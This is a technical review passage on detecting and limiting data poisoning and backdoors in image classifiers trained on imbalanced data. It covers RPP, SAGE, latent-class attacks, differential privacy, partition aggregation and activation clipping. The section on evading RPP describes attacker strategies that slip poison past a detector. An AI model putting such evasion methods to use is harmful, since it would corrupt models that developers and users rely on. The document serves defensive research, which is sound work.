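A detector that catches every poisoned image can still discard many clean ones. At an IR of 100, the training set has 5,450 images, of which 16 would be poisoned at a rate of 0.3%. RPP would catch all 16 BadNets images but also flag about 500 clean ones, more than the nine small classes contain combined.

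### Flagging the images that noise moves least

RPP stands for randomized probability perturbation. It rests on the same observation as SCALE-UP, that a trigger tends to keep its hold on a network when the image is disturbed. The developer first trains a preliminary network on the suspicious dataset. The network must learn the backdoor, or there is nothing to find. The developer then adds random noise to an image, runs the noisy copy through the network and records the largest change in any class's probability. The image's score is the average over J noisy copies:

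s(x) = (1/J) × sum over j of maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|.

Here pₖ(x) is the probability the network gives to class k, and each εⱼ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Lin and colleagues used three noisy copies per image. If the probability of "dog" for a clean photograph of a dog drops from 95% to 30% in every noisy copy, and no other class's probability changes by more, the photograph's score is 0.65. A dog photograph containing the trigger scores close to zero if its probability of "aeroplane" stays near 99%.

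To set the threshold, the developer scores n trusted clean images that were not used for training. With n = 100 and α = 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. RPP flags every training image that scores at or below it.

Imbalance narrows the gap between clean and triggered images that RPP relies on. The detection threshold falls from around 0.5 on balanced data to around 0.001 at an imbalance ratio (IR) of 200, because the model's outputs for some clean images also barely change under perturbation. Lin and colleagues call this adjustment of the threshold self-normalizing. It helps limit false positives, but RPP then catches a triggered image only if the model's output for it is almost perfectly stable.

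Detection also depends on the quality of the preliminary network. In one series of tests on CIFAR-10 at an imbalance ratio of 200, training the network for 100 passes over the data instead of 20 raised detection of BadNets images from 72% to 84%. The size of the target class mattered less. With the smallest class as the target, RPP detected 99.9% of the poisoned examples at an imbalance ratio of 100 and 90.0% at 200.

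### The certificate and its proof

Lin and colleagues also offer a certificate, a condition under which they say RPP is guaranteed to detect a triggered image. Let p be the probability that the network assigns the triggered image to the target class. Let q be an upper limit on the probability that the same image, with noise but no trigger, lands in that class. Let t be an upper limit on the triggered image's score, for which they substitute the detection threshold. The stated condition is that the trigger's size, measured as before by its pixel changes, must be at least

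R = σ[Φ⁻¹(p − t) − Φ⁻¹(q)],

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The theorem assumes that noise always lowers the target class's probability on a triggered image. In tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10, this held for at least 99.6% of triggered images.

The proof shows that every image RPP catches has a trigger of size at least R. The theorem states the converse, that RPP catches every image with such a trigger, which the proof does not establish. The proof starts from a known result about Gaussian noise that limits how often a triggered image with added noise can be classified as the target class. For a small trigger that limit is low, so noise must move the prediction a long way and the score must be high. The proof then assumes that the score is at most t and deduces that the trigger's size is at least R.

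With p = 0.99, t = 0.5, q = 0.05 and σ = 1, R is 1.62. The proof guarantees that a trigger smaller than 1.62 escapes detection, at least if the score is averaged over enough noise samples. A trigger of size 10 may also escape. If the network responds only to an intact, finely detailed pattern, noise destroys the pattern, the prediction changes back and the score is close to 1. The theorem's assumptions don't rule this out. A real certificate would need a lower limit on how often noisy triggered images stay in the target class.

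A developer could not check the condition, because the calculation requires the trigger. The estimate of q is also crude. It comes from the class that appears most often among the noisy copies, and with three copies even a single appearance gives an exact 95% upper limit of about 86%. Using 86% in the example makes R negative, so any trigger would meet the condition. The certificate adds no support to RPP's detection rates, which are experimental results.

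### Two attempts to evade RPP

Lin and colleagues tested two attackers who know how RPP works but can change only the data. One uses a trigger smaller than 0.8, which is too weak to work at low poisoning rates, and compensates by poisoning 10% of the training set. The other relabels 80% of the poisoned images as usual, but adds a noisy version of the trigger to the remaining 20% and keeps their correct labels. This training makes the trigger stop working when noise is added, a fragility that the certificate does not account for. The table gives detection and false positive rates on CIFAR-10.

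| Attack | IR 1 | IR 2 | IR 100 | IR 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak trigger, 10% poison | 99.7 / 15.9 | 92.0 / 12.4 | 71.0 / 22.8 | 46.5 / 23.0 |
| Noisy triggers with correct labels | 90.0 / 6.8 | 81.5 / 13.1 | 61.8 / 16.9 | 59.7 / 26.4 |

The paper describes RPP as robust to the second attack, which seems generous for a method that misses 40% of the poison at an IR of 200. The weak trigger evaded detection even more often at that ratio. The training set would contain about 520 poisoned images, and some 280 of them would survive the cleaning. It is unknown whether 280 are enough for the attack to work, because the tests count flagged images and do not measure attack success after retraining on the rest, which a developer needs to know. An attacker could also use more than 20% of correctly labelled images, or design the trigger to be fragile from the start.

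### More false positives than promised

The false positive rate is supposed to be at most α + 1/(n + 1), or about 6% with 100 calibration images and a 5% setting. The argument comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn rankings into error guarantees. If a new clean image is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in a ranking with the calibration images, it lands at or below the sixth-lowest score with probability 6/101, or 5.9%. (A companion theorem says that at least 96% of clean images pass. That contradicts the 5.9%, and its proof counts one place too many.)

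The reported rates are often several times higher. The table gives their range across imbalance ratios for BadNets attacks, both in the main tests and in later tests where the calibration images had the same class proportions as the training set.

| Dataset | Main tests | Matching class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.2–23.9% | 2.9–11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.9–29.6% | 3.0–12.4% |
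| TinyImageNet, 50 classes | 2.0–31.2% | 1.7–4.7% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 11.6–24.6% | 7.3–13.7% |

An unlucky calibration set does not plausibly explain the 29.6% rate. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, points out that such a set shifts the results for all test points together, so the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With 100 images, the rate for a particular set should exceed 6% about 44% of the time, exceed 10% about 6% of the time, and reach 29.6% less than once in a billion sets.

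A mismatch in class proportions could easily cause this. The main tests apparently used a balanced calibration set of ten images from each of ten classes. Noise tends to push predictions towards the largest class, so predictions for images already in that class may change least. Suppose its ten calibration images have the ten lowest scores. The sixth-lowest score then falls in the middle of that class's scores, and RPP flags about 55% of its images. At an IR of 200, the class makes up 96% of the training set. This is an extreme case, but the lower rates in the right-hand column suggest that something similar happened.

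Mismatched class proportions cannot fully explain the false positives. On balanced CIFAR-10, where the proportions already match, the false positive rate was 19.6% for the Narcissus attack and 16.2% for Sleeper Agent. For WaNet at an imbalance ratio of 100, matching the proportions lowered the rate only from 24.9% to 23.0%.

The remaining possible cause is the preliminary network, which trains on the inspected images but not on the calibration images. *ConfHit* (2026) states that the standard guarantee requires the score to be trained independently of both the calibration data and the new example. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) uses a weaker condition, which allows training to involve both as long as it treats them alike. RPP meets neither condition. If noise disturbs the predictions less on images the network has already fitted, too many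 clean training images will fall below the threshold. Noise could also disturb those predictions more, since a confident prediction can drop further.

Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in their own check of the guarantee. They set aside 1,000 clean images that the network had not trained on, calibrated on some and measured false positives on the others. With 100 calibration images and the 5% setting, the false positive rates were between 4.0% and 5.5%, within the bound. They label these figures as 95th percentiles over 300 repetitions, but in theory the 95th percentile should be about 10%, so the figures look more like averages.

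The training explanation fits that check but not every result. With BadNets on balanced CIFAR-10, the rate was 5.9%, as promised, although the network had presumably trained on those images too. The reported rates also may not all refer to training images. With 18 poisoned digits, detecting one in a single run gives a rate of 5.6%, so the 0.1% in the first table implies either dozens of runs or a larger set of triggered images from elsewhere. A simple experiment would settle the matter by comparing false positives on clean images the network trained on with those on clean images it did not, using the same network and threshold for both.

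If training is the cause, the problem is easy to fix. The developer could include the calibration images when training the preliminary network, so that it treats both groups alike, or train on half of the data and inspect the other half. Class proportions would still have to match.

### A guarantee on average and a class of 25

Even a guarantee that holds exactly can allow a small class to disappear. The overall false positive rate is a weighted average,

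overall rate = sum over classes of (class's share of clean images × class's own rate),

so small classes hardly count. At an IR of 200 on CIFAR-10 with step imbalance, the nine small classes have 25 images each, or 225 of 5,225. A detector could flag all 225 and nothing else and have a false positive rate of 4.3%, inside the 5% setting.

Conformal methods have shown this kind of unevenness before. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) studies systems that suggest a short list of labels, such as possible plant species, with a guarantee that the list usually contains the right one. The same weighting applies, so when the plant is a rare species, the list can omit the correct label much more often than the guarantee suggests. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (Liu, Huang and Ong, 2025) measures this on a version of CIFAR-100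 with an IR of 100. With a single threshold, the lists included the correct label more often than promised for large classes and less often for small ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each class requires images that small classes don't have. With the permitted error set at 5%, a class needs at least 19 calibration images before even its lowest score can serve as a threshold. A class with 25 training images would therefore need at least 19 more that are kept out of training. Ding and colleagues, who did not study poison detection, note that developers usually spend most of their rare examples on training and have few or none left. They suggest blending each class's own threshold with the shared one, although the overall error could then, in theory, reach twice the permitted level.

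It is not clear which classes RPP's false positives come from. If noise pushes all predictions towards the largest class, most of them may fall in that class, where they would do the least harm. Lin and colleagues warn of uneven false positives for underrepresented groups but give no rates by class.

RPP was also tested on naturally imbalanced data, using ten classes drawn at random from iNaturalist-2018, a collection of wildlife photographs with 8,142 species. The classes kept their natural sizes. Across six kinds of attack, RPP found 74.8% to 87.1% of the poison, with false positive rates of 10.9% to 24.3%. This shows that the results do not depend on artificially thinned datasets. But ten classes have almost no long tail, and 100 calibration images could cover at most 100 of the 8,142 species.

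### Cleaning from 22 verified images

RPP's trusted images are all clean. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that an investigator has also confirmed a few poisoned examples. Their standard set of 22 images for CIFAR-10 contains two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. They consider only clean-label attacks.

SAGE starts with a network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to give similar features to images of the same class. The attacker's data play no part in this training. SAGE then compares each suspicious image with the 22 verified ones:

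poison score = sum of exp(τ × similarity) over verified poison / sum of exp(τ × similarity) over all verified images.

The constant τ, learned in training, controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes images that score at least 0.5. SAGE cannot overfit the 22 images because it fits nothing to them.

Han, Atefi and colleagues first tested SAGE against three attacks that use 500 altered images to make a network misclassify one particular picture. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and removed between 769 and 995 images in all, less than 2% of the training set. The attacks then succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. A rival method, EPIC, did about as well against one of the attacks but removed 20,000 images.

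Backdoors were harder to remove. Three of the four backdoors tested came from *Wicked Oddities*, in which the attacker puts the trigger on the most unusual images of the target class. The table gives attack success after cleaning and retraining.

| Attack | No cleaning | SAGE | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 89.2% |
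| *Wicked Oddities*, blended picture | 93.8% | 46.2% | 93.8% |
| *Wicked Oddities*, stripes | 93.7% | 34.0% | 93.8% |

Activation clustering failed against poison placed on unusual images but worked well against Narcissus, even though it found only 9.3% of the Narcissus poison in Lin and colleagues' balanced test. A detector's measured performance evidently depends a good deal on who sets up the attack. A method called FLARE reduced the success rate of all four attacks to about 10% or below, but it discarded so much data that clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.

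All of these datasets were balanced, so SAGE's performance on a long tail is unknown, but one experiment gives reason for concern. SAGE removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when the verified clean images were a random sample, compared with about 200 when there were two per class. The main results imply 270 to 510 for the two-per-class set. An image from a class with no verified clean example may resemble the verified poison more than it resembles any of the verified clean images.

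Inspecting long-tailed data at random would leave many such gaps. In the version of CIFAR-10 with an IR of 100, shown in the table near the beginning, a random sample of 20 images has a 92% chance of containing none from the smallest class, so the investigator would have to seek out rare classes.

Confirming poison is also difficult. Han, Atefi and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of the poison in attacks of this kind. The SAGE tests did not include cases where a poisoned image gets into the verified clean set, or where the attacker makes the poisoned images less alike. Making them less alike would undermine the method, since SAGE can find only poison that resembles the examples it has.

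### An unknown class hidden inside a known one

A class that the developer does not know exists is an extreme case of a rare class. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attacker who adds images of something outside the classifier's list of classes and labels them all as one known class. An access-control system trained on such data might treat a type of intruder as staff. The attack needs no trigger, and ordinary testing cannot reveal it because the test set has no images of the hidden class.

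Yang and colleagues tested all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For each pair, they removed one class from the list of classes and relabelled all its training images as the other, the attacker's target class. The networks assigned 93.4% of new images from the removed class to the target class. Their accuracy on the nine remaining classes was 93.0%, compared with 93.5% for clean networks. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, the attack's success rate was 77.2%.

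A clean network also has to assign images of an unknown class to a known one, and it may well label most cats as dogs. Yang and colleagues do not subtract these cases, but they paired each hidden class with all nine possible targets, so a clean network would score exactly one ninth, or 11%, on average. Most of the 93.4% is therefore due to the poison.

The hidden class had as many training images as any other class, so on CIFAR-10 half of the images labelled as the target class belonged to the hidden class. The mixture formula suggests that far fewer mislabelled images would be enough, because no correctly labelled images of the hidden class compete with them. No experiment has yet established the minimum number.

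Their detector examines only the finished network and 30 clean images from each known class. It first works out which internal features the network uses to recognise each class. It then searches for an artificial input that the network assigns confidently to some class although its features resemble none of them. In a clean network, such an input should be hard to find. In a poisoned one, the hidden class supplies it. The search starts from 64 random points and minimises

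average similarity to the known classes + β × uncertainty of the prediction,

where β sets the balance between the two. If a confident input has a low enough similarity, the detector reports a hidden class and names the class that absorbed it. The artificial inputs can even hint at what was hidden. When the hidden class was aeroplanes, many of them contained cross shapes like a fuselage and wings.

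Yang and colleagues measured detection of poisoned networks by the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. They counted a poisoned network as detected only if the method also named the right target class.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| *MM-BD* | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The older methods look for the effects of a trigger, so their failure is unsurprising. The new method is clearly better but far from reliable. With only ten clean networks for each dataset, one false alarm is a rate of 10%, so the experiment cannot show how the detector would behave at the 5% setting that *MM-BD* uses.

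Legitimate rare examples could also cause false alarms. If 1% of the genuine images in a class belong to an unusual subgroup, a random sample of 30 clean images from that class has a 74% chance of including none of them. A network that has correctly learned the subgroup might then appear to contain a hidden foreign class. Yang and colleagues tested only whole classes of equal size, so their tests could not have revealed this problem.

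## Limits on the influence of a few examples and their cost to honest rare data

A developer who cannot find the poisoned examples can still limit how much a few examples change the model. This limit also applies to honest examples, including the only correctly labelled picture of a rare species. How much it harms performance on a rare group depends on the method and on how many honest examples the group has.

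### Differential privacy as a cap

Differential privacy is a property of randomised training procedures, originally meant to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. In its pure form, changing one training example can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. Changing k examples one after another multiplies it by at most e^ε each time, so

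P(outcome with k poisoned examples) ≤ e^(kε) × P(outcome with clean data).

For five poisoned examples, the factor is about 148 when ε is 1 and about 1.65 when ε is 0.1. Suppose training on clean data has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that gives a certain triggered image the attacker's label. Five poisoned examples could raise that chance to 14.8% when ε is 1, but only to 0.165% when ε is 0.1.

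Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a corresponding result for the attacker's expected cost, a measure of how far the trained model falls short of the attacker's goal. To cut a positive cost to a tenth of its value, the attacker needs at least 3 poisoned examples when ε is 1 and at least 24 when ε is 0.1. The proof covers an attacker who knows all the training data and the algorithm, but not the random noise. The paper's own attacks achieved less than the bound allows, so the real protection may be stronger.

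The guarantee for neural networks is usually weaker, because it adds a small probability δ to the bound and has a much larger ε. At an ε of 6.23, a typical value in experiments, a single example could multiply a probability by about 500. The guarantee is then almost worthless against poisoning, and any protection has to come from how the training method works.

That method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example, clips any gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds random noise to the total. Goldblum and colleagues cite evidence that poisoned examples produce longer gradients than clean ones, and that these gradients point in different directions. Clipping reduces the extra length, and the noise obscures the difference in direction.

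Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested DP-SGD against an attack that subtly alters 1% of CIFAR-10's training images to make the network misclassify one chosen picture. With enough noise, DP-SGD cut the attack's success from 90% to 1%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.6%. An attacker who prepared for the defence still succeeded 40% of the time. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes an early test in which DP-SGD gave some protection against other kinds of poisoning but did poorly against backdoors.

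### The loss of accuracy in small groups

Honest rare examples also produce long gradients. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of handwritten eights in a training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits unchanged. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the eights and less than 3 for the other digits. Clipping therefore removed more of the training signal from the eights than from the other digits.

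| Training method | Accuracy on "8" (500 images) | Accuracy on "2" (about 6,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping only | 93% | – |
| Noise only | 93% | – |
| Clipping and noise (ε = 6.23) | 77% | 98% |

Clipping and noise did much more damage together than separately. Without clipping, the gradients for the eights were large enough to stand out from the noise, but clipping shrank them to about the size of the noise. When the class had only 50 images, a model trained privately with ε below 10 could not learn it at all.

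Oversampling, the usual remedy for small classes, conflicts with the cap on each example's influence. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't hold for examples that count more than once.

How much accuracy a group loses under differentially private training depends on the complexity of its data as well as its size. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one case in which accuracy fell by 7 points on well-represented classes and 68 points on an underrepresented one. On two other datasets, however, the minority group did not always lose more. A varied majority can have larger gradients than a uniform minority.

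Some of the loss might come from poor settings, since researchers often reuse the learning rate and other choices that suit ordinary training. De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) suggested that tuning them for private training could remove the disparity. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Demelius, Kowald and colleagues tested this on tables of personal records, photographs of faces, and a set of digits with about 90% of the eights removed. Tuning sometimes gave a better balance between accuracy and fairness, but it did not reliably remove the disparity. It also used up some of the privacy guarantee, because the choice of settings reveals something about the data.

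In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ranked test images of digits and CIFAR-10 objects by how atypical they were, measured by how much each one added to the variation in its class. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on typical and atypical images, while networks trained with differential privacy at an ε of 8 did markedly worse on the atypical ones. This is close to a direct test of how much private training harms honest rare data, though the training sets contained no poison.

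Zhang and colleagues also conclude from a theorem in the study, about a simple two-layer network, that adding more atypical data no longer helps under private training, but the theorem does not show this. They increase how atypical the examples are while keeping the number of examples fixed. In the same formula, the bound on the error falls as the class gains training images.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, provide a more useful formula for judging whether extra data would help. In their bound on a group's test loss, the part due to privacy noise is proportional to the noise divided by the group's share of the data. For a fixed ε and length of training, the necessary noise is itself inversely proportional to the size of the whole dataset. Combining the two, the size of the dataset cancels out and the privacy term is proportional to

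1 / (number of examples in the group × ε).

A developer who makes ε ten times smaller would therefore need about ten times as many examples of the rare group to keep this term the same. The formula comes from an idealised two-class network, so the exact proportion may not hold for real networks.

### Voting among separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit influence without adding noise. They divide the training set into parts that share no examples, train one model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based only on the image's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding one image never moves another to a different part.

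The guarantee follows from counting votes. An added or deleted example changes one part and therefore at most one model. At worst, that model switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two votes. The prediction is therefore safe against

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

additions and deletions, rounded down. If a tie would go to the runner-up, the gap has to be reduced by one before halving. With 140 votes against 60, no 39 changes can alter the answer. Editing an existing image counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new version may land in another.

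*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. The guarantee does not depend on what the poison looks like, so it also applies to natural triggers and edge-case examples.

The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. On CIFAR-10, the vote among 50 models was right on 70.2% of clean test images, and at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and safe against nine changes. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.7%, and the number of changes that at least half of the images could withstand fell to five. More models allow larger winning margins in principle, but here the models were too inaccurate to produce them.

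The harm to rare classes is far greater. If a class has 50 images and there are 250 parts, at most 50 parts can contain one, so at least 200 models are trained without the class. With random assignment, the average is about 205. These models don't learn to predict the class, so the correct answer gets at most about 50 votes. It can still win if the other 200 votes are spread over many classes, but most of them will probably go to the most similar-looking common class.

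The guarantee then makes the wrong answer harder to correct. Suppose 147 models vote for the similar class and 45 for the right one. Adding any 50 examples to the training set cannot change that answer, even if all 50 are correctly labelled photographs of the rare class. Levine and Feizi report only average accuracy, so their results do not show how often this happens. On a set of traffic signs with classes of unequal size, accuracy was 89.2% with 50 models and 55.9% with 100.

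They also offer a version that defends against attackers who can change labels but not images. All the models share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, and each uses only the labels in its own part. With 250 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 90.3%, and half the test images were safe against 124 changed labels. Sharing features helps each model make much better use of a few labels, but 200 of the models would still have no label for the class with 50 examples.

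*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later method that uses each example to train several models, which spreads rare images and poison equally across more models. PATE, a private form of voting, adds noise to the vote count. According to *SoK*, PATE harms small groups less than DP-SGD does at similar levels of privacy, and the harm is smallest at an intermediate number of models.

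### Clipping activations after training

A developer who receives a finished model cannot retrain it in parts, but can limit the signals inside it. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that backdoors cause abnormally large activations. Most modern networks place no upper limit on a neuron's output, so a trigger can produce a signal strong enough to override everything else in the image. The defence caps the output of each neuron, or each group of neurons that detect the same pattern, without changing the network's weights.

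Wang, Miller and Kesidis applied the idea to class imbalance in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023; journal version 2025). They regard backdoors and class imbalance as overfitting that gives some classes too large a lead, either the attacker's target or the common ones. Their method finds each class's largest possible lead, as *MM-BD* does, then lowers the ceilings on neuron activations to shrink those leads.

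A backdoored model usually handles clean images well, so the developer chooses ceilings that keep its scores on a small clean set unchanged. A model trained on imbalanced data makes mistakes on clean images from rare classes, so its scores have to change, and the developer instead fits the ceilings to the correct labels of a small balanced set.

On balanced CIFAR-10, clipping with 50 clean images per class lowered the success rate of a BadNets patch backdoor from 99.4% to 2.2% and of WaNet from 96.3% to 4.2%, but reduced clean accuracy by about three points. It was unreliable against a faint chessboard pattern, which still succeeded 26% of the time on average, with large differences between runs. Comparing the clipped and original networks on each input lowered the success rate of every attack to below 4%.

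The results for imbalance, with an IR of 100, were as follows:

| Training set | No clipping | Clipping meant for backdoors | Clipping meant for imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, long-tailed | 73.4% | 72.6% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10, half the classes small | 67.9% | 67.6% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR-100, long-tailed | 40.9% | 40.4% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-100, half the classes small | 39.2% | 39.1% | 37.1% |

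Clipping designed to counter backdoors did not repair imbalance, but it reduced the average accuracy of imbalanced models only slightly. As far as average accuracy can show, it harmed small classes the least of these defences. In the last row, the small classes had five images each and the network had hardly learned them, so there was nothing for clipping to recover.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that both problems are one kind of overfitting. When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty on large leads and fitted the ceilings to the balanced images alone, accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 was still 80.1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from correctly labelled, balanced data. The smallest class had only 50 training images, and the clean set supplied another 50. Wang and colleagues did not test how much training directly on the clean images would have improved the network.

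Wang and colleagues also never clipped a model that was both imbalanced and poisoned. A developer with such a model would not know whether to preserve its scores or change them, and preserving them could leave a bias against a rare class in place. They suggest running both versions side by side but leave this for future work.

### Mixing and cutting images

Strong data augmentation limits the influence of a few examples less directly, by altering images so that the network rarely trains on one in its original form. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Both methods make it harder for the network to learn a separate label for one isolated image.

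Borgnia and colleagues put a small patch on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images of the target class. When every image in the class had the patch, CutMix reduced attack success from 100% to 36% and mixup did not reduce it. When a tenth of the class had the patch, success fell from 57% to 23% with CutMix and to 42% with mixup. They suggest that CutMix often cuts through the patch, while mixup leaves the whole patch faintly visible.

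The defences ranked differently against the attack on one chosen picture. Mixup halved the attack's success rate to 45%, while CutMix reduced it only to 75%. Attackers who prepared for the defence succeeded 72% of the time against Mixup and 60% against CutMix. The strongest methods did better, but they lowered clean accuracy by about five or six points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's title.

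All these tests used balanced data. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10 described earlier, a randomly chosen partner for an image from the smallest class comes from the three largest classes 79% of the time, so the rare image shares its label with a common class in most of its appearances. Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests this does little harm on average. At an IR of 100, mixup raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.6 points on the long-tailed set and lowered it by 1.5 points when half the classes were small.

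Augmentation is probably a poor defence against edge-case poison. If the attacker has mislabelled a Southwest plane, the plane itself is the poison, so cutting up the photograph does not separate a trigger from the rest of the picture. The attacks tested did not include natural triggers or edge-case examples.

### When the conflict is unavoidable

Feldman argued that an accurate learner has to memorise one-of-a-kind examples, and a cap on influence limits memorisation by definition. With pure differential privacy, an example's memorisation score cannot exceed (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). For a group of examples, ε is multiplied by their number, which gives these maximum changes in any probability, in percentage points:

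| Examples added or changed | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 46 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 24 | 99 |
| 50 | 24 | 99 | 100 |

The table applies equally to honest and poisoned examples. At an ε of 0.1, no image could have a memorisation score above 0.05, although thousands of CIFAR-100 images scored far higher in Feldman and Zhang's experiments. If a group has five honest examples and the developer wants protection against five poisoned ones, no choice of ε will limit the influence of the poisoned examples without placing the same limit on the honest ones.

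Part of the conflict between limiting the influence of a few examples and learning from honest rare data is unavoidable, with or without differential privacy. Suppose a training method guarantees that adding any five examples can't change the model's answer for a rare bird. If the developer trains without any pictures of the bird, then adds five honest ones and retrains, the answer stays the same. Any method that treats all examples alike faces this limit.

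The conflict eases the more honest examples outnumber poisoned ones. At an ε of 0.1, five poisoned examples can shift a probability by at most 24 points, while the model could in principle learn almost everything about a group from 50 honest ones. More generally, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. For a class that makes up 0.4% of the data and takes ten examples to learn, n is about 2,500. A set of 12,406 images could then tolerate around five poisoned ones, up to a constant factor.

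Existing methods learn much less from rare examples than these limits allow. In the table, 50 examples can have almost unlimited influence at an ε of 1, yet DP-SGD could not learn 50 handwritten eights at any ε below 10. Better algorithms might therefore ease the conflict even without more data.

### Collecting and checking rare examples

More rare data helps only if the honest share grows, and an attacker may be supplying some of the new examples. Verified examples help more because the developer can exempt them from the cap. In partition aggregation, for example, the developer could give 50 verified images of a rare class to all 250 models. The guarantee would still hold, since each unverified example would affect only one model. Levine and Feizi apply the same principle when they share unlabelled images among the models.

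Each part of the long-tailed CIFAR-10 set would hold only about 50 other images, so the verified images would have to be given less weight, or the developer would have to verify images of the common classes too. A developer who uses DP-SGD only to protect against poisoning, and not for privacy, could leave the gradients of verified examples unclipped. The developer could also train on trusted data first, but Xu and Chen show that this helps less as the features of the two datasets diverge.

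No experiment has measured how well limiting the influence of a few examples works on a poisoned long-tailed dataset. The 2025 and 2026 studies of private training measured accuracy on small or unusual groups but did not add poison, while the main tests of partition aggregation and augmentation did not report accuracy on rare groups. The closest evidence is the federated experiment in which Krum blocked a backdoor but also excluded honest participants who held images of rare planes.

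Verification also works best for rare groups that someone has thought to look for. In Feldman's example with 50,000 subpopulations, about 8,500 of the 50,000 training images are the only examples of their subpopulations. A team could check their labels by hand if it knew which images they were. Collecting a second example of each would be much harder, and every new batch of data would bring more one-of-a-kind images.
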